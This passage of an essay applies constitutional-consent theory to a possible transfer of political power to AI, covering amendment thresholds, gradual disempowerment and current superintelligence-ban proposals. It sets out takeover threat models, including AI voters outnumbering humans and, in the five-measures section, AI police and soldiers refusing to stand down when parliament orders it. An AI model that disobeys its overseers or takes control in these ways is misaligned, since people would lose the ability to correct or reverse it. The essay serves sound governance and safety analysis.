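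A rational person would have good reasons to refuse such a broad rule. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock pointed out that people save effort by adopting a rule for repeated choices, such as always taking the same train. The saving grows with each repetition. A permanent handover happens only once, so a rule for it would save only one negotiation, though that negotiation could be enormous with billions of people.

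Suppose a woman expects the three-quarters rule to be worth 100 to her, because it would speed up decisions about pandemics and shipping, and would count an unwanted handover as a loss of 5,000. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that the rule will lead to an unwanted handover, her expected loss is 50 and she should accept the rule. At 5%, the expected loss is 250 and she should refuse it.

She could also ask for an exception, so that three-quarters could decide everything except the transfer of final authority. That would give her the 100 without the risk. People who wanted the rule only for pandemics and shipping would lose nothing. People who hoped to use the rule for a handover would be disappointed, and they could veto the exception. But insisting on a rule without it would make their purpose obvious. Objectors would then treat the vote on the rule as a vote on the handover, and unanimity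 would be no easier to reach.

She should also ask who can change the threshold. If three-quarters can decide any question, they can decide that a bare majority will be enough next time.

Some safeguards might persuade her to accept a lower threshold. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock argued that people have less to fear from losing a vote when laws must apply generally. A handover would therefore be less frightening if the AIs' laws had to treat everybody alike, provided that this condition lasted.

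### What existing constitutions allow

A supporter might say that people don't need a new agreement, because their constitutions already allow very large changes without unanimous consent. How large depends on the country and the procedure.

| Procedure | Agreement required | What it could do for a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US statute | Majorities in both houses of Congress and the president's signature | Delegate powers that a later Congress can take back |
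| US constitutional amendment (Article V) | Two-thirds of both houses, then three-quarters of the states | Possibly transfer the powers of American government |
| German constitutional amendment (Article 79) | Two-thirds of both chambers | Nothing that ends democracy or the people's role as the source of state authority |

Even defenders of broad delegation give reasons why a statute cannot make a handover final. A constitutional amendment under Article V is a more serious possibility, because it can change who makes the laws. The one remaining exception to the amendment power is that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. If a handover counted as taking that vote away, any of the 50 states could veto it. Supporters could reply that the states would still have equal votes in a Senate that no longer had the final say. They could also try to repeal the exception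 first, though lawyers disagree about whether that would work.

Article V requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment, regardless of how many people live in them. By the 2020 census, the 38 smallest states, enough to ratify an amendment, held about 40% of the population of the 50 states. The 13 smallest, enough to block one, held about 4%. Article V can therefore protect a tiny minority or override a majority, depending on where people live.

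Germany's Basic Law is stricter. Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the principle that all state authority comes from the people. The standard case would violate at least the last of these, so the amendment would be invalid even if every member of parliament voted for it.

The ban binds Germany's institutions more than its people, so it conflicts less than it seems to with Buchanan's approach, which gives no reason to forbid something that everybody wants. Article 146 allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution. In its 2009 ruling on the Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court held that German institutions could not give up the country's sovereignty by joining a European federal state, because only the people could decide that directly. Locke had made much the same argument about legislatures.

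Like the British Parliament, the United States and Germany could each hand over at most their own country.

### Whether living people agreed to the rules they inherited

The theory would justify a handover under Article V only if everyone had accepted Article V's threshold, and the founding generation did not accept it unanimously. The Articles of Confederation, the earlier American constitution, required every state legislature to approve an amendment, but the new Constitution took effect among the ratifying states once nine of the 13 had approved it. Rhode Island did not join until 1790, when its convention voted 34 to 32 to ratify. Enslaved people and almost all women had no vote, and nobody now alive took part.

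Buchanan's social contract is conceptual and requires no historical agreement, so it doesn't show that actual people authorized a particular loss. An essay on Econlib suggests that it may be better, in theory and in practice, to attribute state action to "coercion" than to a "conceptual contract". The concern is that a false belief in the contract helps governments extend their powers.

One could argue instead that people accept an inherited constitution when they are free to amend it and choose not to. This argument is more persuasive than inferring consent from obedience, but it works only if amendment is fairly easy. Under Article V, 35 of the 50 states could want a different threshold and still fail to get it, so the survival of the old threshold would hardly show that people agreed with it. The survival of Article 79(3) is even weaker evidence of agreement, since parliament cannot legally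 remove the principles the article protects.

Even someone who accepts Article V may have accepted it only for certain kinds of change. Americans have used it to create an income tax, limit presidents to two terms and lower the voting age, and after each amendment they could still pass another. A permanent handover would end that power. A supporter of the handover can fairly point out that constitutions often have to deal with things their founders never imagined, such as aircraft, but a law about aircraft leaves citizens in charge of the next law.

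So an amendment might make an American handover legal, but it would not provide the consent the theory requires. The 20% could truthfully say they had never agreed to let three-quarters of the states decide on a handover.

### Whether a constitution can hold back a majority

Even if people agreed unanimously that a majority could not authorize a handover, that limit would still have to last. De Jasay (1994), in *The Rule of Forces, the Force of Rules*, doubted that constitutional limits survive once enough people want to remove them.

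He compared a democratic constitution to a vow. Unlike a contract, a vow has no other party to enforce it, so the person who made it can release himself. If a society votes to break its own constitutional promise, the officials who should uphold the promise take their orders from the same voters. Usually no such vote is needed, because people can reinterpret the promise.

De Jasay thinks a higher threshold doesn't solve this, because the people who would gain from a change can buy off part of the minority that blocks it. Suppose 70 of 100 voters want to remove a protection for property, and the constitution requires 75 votes. Removing it would let them take 28 from each of 25 people, or 700 in all. They can pay five of their opponents 50 each to change sides and keep 450. Under unanimity the scheme would fail, because they would have to compensate everyone they took from.

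Supporters of a handover who expected AI to bring great wealth could do the same. Wicksell would have wanted them to compensate everyone who stood to lose, but under a three-quarters rule they could stop paying once they had three-quarters of the votes.

De Jasay had some evidence that constitutional limits are weak. Italy's constitution, he noted, required a balanced budget, and the government balanced it by borrowing. In Cato Unbound's *Government, Bound or Unbound?* (2008), he cited a clause of the South African constitution that required a two-thirds majority of parliament to remove mixed-race voters from the common electoral roll in the Cape. The courts upheld the clause in the 1950s, but the government then enlarged the Senate and filled it with supporters to get the two-thirds. De Jasay compared a constitution that nobody can legally amend to a padlock without a key, and added that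 "there is always the locksmith". The comparison also applies to Article 79(3) of Germany's constitution, which forbids certain amendments altogether.

Buchanan hoped that a constitution requiring government to treat everyone equally would prevent a majority from enriching itself at the minority's expense. De Jasay replied that people can define equality in many ways. Suppose one person earns 20,000 and another earns 100,000, and the state needs 24,000. It can charge each of them 12,000, or it can charge each 20% of income, or 4,000 and 20,000. Both taxes are uniform, and a majority can choose whichever suits it. An AI government that had promised to treat everyone equally would have the same freedom.

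In *From Redistributive Churning to the Plantation State*, a review of de Jasay's *The State*, Buchanan (1986) conceded that modern governments seemed to fit de Jasay's description. But he thought de Jasay had romanticized life without a state and overlooked what American constitutional history showed was possible. In his view, people would have to place the state "in bounds of our own choosing". Buchanan knew that de Jasay considered this a dream, but said that for others it was the challenge that made the work worthwhile.

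This is more a statement of purpose than a refutation. Buchanan himself became gloomier, writing in *Notes on the Liberal Constitution* (1994) that the kind of constitution he wanted existed nowhere, though he saw some grounds for optimism in the long run. He also wrote there, in a passage DBx quotes, that unless people recovered an eighteenth-century understanding of constitutions, governments would "remain basically unchained".

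De Jasay's argument is also too strong if it means that no inconvenient limit can last. Every American state still has two senators, although most Americans live in large states that would gain from a change. He allowed for some exceptions, including taboos and limits on how much a government can tax. He thought a limit was safest when different groups had enough power to check each other. Ordinary people have had some of that power for centuries because rulers needed them as soldiers, workers and taxpayers, but AI could take it away.

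### How a handover could happen without a decision

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society even if no AI ever tried to seize it. They think institutions serve people both because people control them directly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions can't function without people. They say people may underestimate how much this dependence matters because it has never been absent.

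A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Oil revenue weakens that reason, and profits from AI companies might do the same. Rulers also have to avoid antagonizing their soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would make this less of a concern. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need an AI's help to understand them.

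Competition makes each of these changes hard to refuse. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Trying to fix one problem can also make another worse. For example, if the state takes some of the AI companies' profits and gives everyone an income, people are no longer poor, but they now rely on a state that no longer needs them.

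Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild version of this future, in which people are safe and prosperous and still hold elections, but the results have little effect on what happens. This is close to the standard case, except that nobody voted for it. They think the loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible".

Their argument relies mostly on reasoning about incentives and on historical comparisons, not all of which support it. Norway has remained a democracy despite having a great deal of oil money since the 1970s, though it was already a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work and pay taxes. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving before it could replace soldiers and officials, people would keep much of their influence.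 But the argument only requires progress to continue until governments can manage without most people's help.

Buchanan and Tullock's theory is hard to apply to a gradual handover because so little of it involves voting. One firm replaces its accountants with AI, another replaces its managers, and a voter asks an AI which candidate to support. Each choice has only a tiny effect on everyone else. None of them is a collective decision, so even a rule requiring unanimity for every act of government would not apply to them.

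Power could also shift because people wanted to be fair. If people came to believe that some AIs were conscious and wanted to run their own lives, they might let these AIs own property, earn wages and refuse work, and later let them vote. A court might start the process by ruling that existing laws already protected the AIs. Even AIs with ordinary human values could end up in charge, because software is easy to copy and the AIs could come to outnumber people. Taking these rights back would be difficult, since people would by then regard the AIs as persons.

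This outcome is far from certain. Cheap copying could also drive the AIs' wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them little economic power. People might see the danger and refuse them the vote, or offer them their own territory. Granting rights, unlike replacing accountants with AIs, usually takes a deliberate public act, so people could require a large majority for it.

### Five measures, each of them reversible

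Suppose a country passes the following laws over 20 years. On the day each one passes, parliament can repeal it by simple majority.

| Measure | Who decides afterwards? | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems rule on tax and benefit claims, with appeal to a human official | Parliament and its officials | Policy |
| 2. A tax on AI companies replaces income tax and pays for a universal income | Parliament | Policy |
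| 3. AI systems take over most policing and defence, under parliament's orders | Parliament, if the systems obey | Policy in form |
| 4. AI systems may own property, make contracts and refuse work | Parliament | Change to established rights |
| 5. AI systems that pass a test of competence may vote | An electorate of people and AIs | Choice of rules |

If the test is who will make later decisions, the country reaches the constitutional stage at the fifth measure. Suppose it has 100 million human voters and soon adds 300 million AI voters. The AIs would then have three-quarters of the votes, enough to pass almost anything without a single human vote, and humans could not take the vote back from them even if every human wanted to.

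Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning about rights implies that the fourth measure would already need more than a simple majority, because companies that owned their AI systems would lose valuable property. They could object on the same grounds as a landowner whose neighbours want to change the zoning.

The third measure may be the most dangerous, although it looks like routine administration. After it passes, parliament can still vote to bring back human police and soldiers, but if the AIs refused to stand down, it would have nobody to enforce the vote. Human armies sometimes disobey too, but they consist of many people with families among the public, who seldom all refuse at once, whereas copies of one AI system might.

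A person who waited until the fifth measure to insist on unanimity could therefore be too late. It would be safer to require near-unanimity for any measure that, combined with the laws already in force, could leave people unable to reverse course. This extends Buchanan and Tullock's theory, which compared voting rules one activity at a time. The requirement would be hard to apply, because people would disagree about which measures met that test, and somebody would have to decide.

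High thresholds for individual measures might not be enough. Suppose 100 voters fall into five groups of 20, and each group opposes a different one of the five measures. Every measure then gets 80 votes and passes, even under a three-quarters rule, although no voter wants all five. A single vote on the whole package might well fail.

People can also underestimate a risk by looking at one measure at a time. Suppose each of five measures has a 10% chance of making AI control permanent, independently of the others. The chance that people can still reverse course after all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If an unwanted permanent handover is again 20 times as bad as being denied a wanted one, and an unwanted reversible handover is twice as bad, a single measure needs about 79% support, while all five together need about 90%. An 80% majority would therefore be large enough to approve any one measure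 but too small to approve all five.

A country could reduce the danger by giving each law an expiry date and holding a regular vote on the combined effect of all such laws. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, for example by tracking how many major company decisions AIs make. They also propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They warn that the more such limits cost, the more firms and governments will try to get round them, and that one country acting alone may fall behind.

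### Who would decide under current proposals

Most current proposals address whether companies may build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), not whether it should rule. They differ on who would decide and how much agreement the decision would require.

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the statement, says the ban should stay until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". In September 2026, US Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar proposed a permanent ban in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should share limits on how capable superintelligence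 becomes relative to people.

| Proposal | Who decides | By what rule | If they don't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | "Broad" consensus and "strong" support, without figures | Once imposed, the ban continues |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress and the president | Ordinary legislation | Development continues |
| OpenAI's proposal | AI companies | Agreement among the companies | Each company sets its own limits |

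The Statement comes closest to Buchanan and Tullock's approach, because it would require wide agreement before a dangerous change and make the ban the starting point. Its two conditions address different kinds of disagreement. Scientists can help settle whether a system is controllable, but not whether people want it. But "strong public buy-in" could mean 60% or 95%, and most people would probably call 80% strong. The buy-in condition also covers only building superintelligence, so people could approve that and still refuse to be ruled by it. In *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, one signatory calls for a global consensus, arguing that without it everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits, which is similar to Wicksell's complaint about taxes.

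The Act would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The second definition would not cover gradual disempowerment, which needs no plan, but the first might cover the systems that make it possible. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

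Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that the bill faced long odds in Congress. Even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal the ban as easily as any other statute, and superintelligence might then be impossible to reverse. Making the ban last would require a constitutional amendment under Article V, and de Jasay would doubt that even an amendment would last.

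The physicist Aguirre (2023), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also wants to stop companies from building such systems. In *Keep the Future Human* he argues for closing the "gates" to them and developing AI tools instead. On the essay's website, he says people can impose these limits "via our governments", as they have for nuclear technologies and weapons of mass destruction. One could also argue from consent that no company may replace humanity without humanity's agreement. But governments can act without anything like unanimity, since democracies usually legislate by majority and dictatorships don't need their citizens' votes.

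Altman and Brockman also want to keep people in control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people themselves became more capable.

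An agreement among companies would be unanimous in the narrow sense that each could refuse to join. Everyone else would bear the risk without a vote. Because the limits would move, the plan could also run into the same difficulty as the five measures. The companies might have good evidence for each small increase and never ask whether people would have accepted the total. They could guard against this by comparing each new limit with the original as well as the previous one, and by letting people outside the companies reject any new limit.
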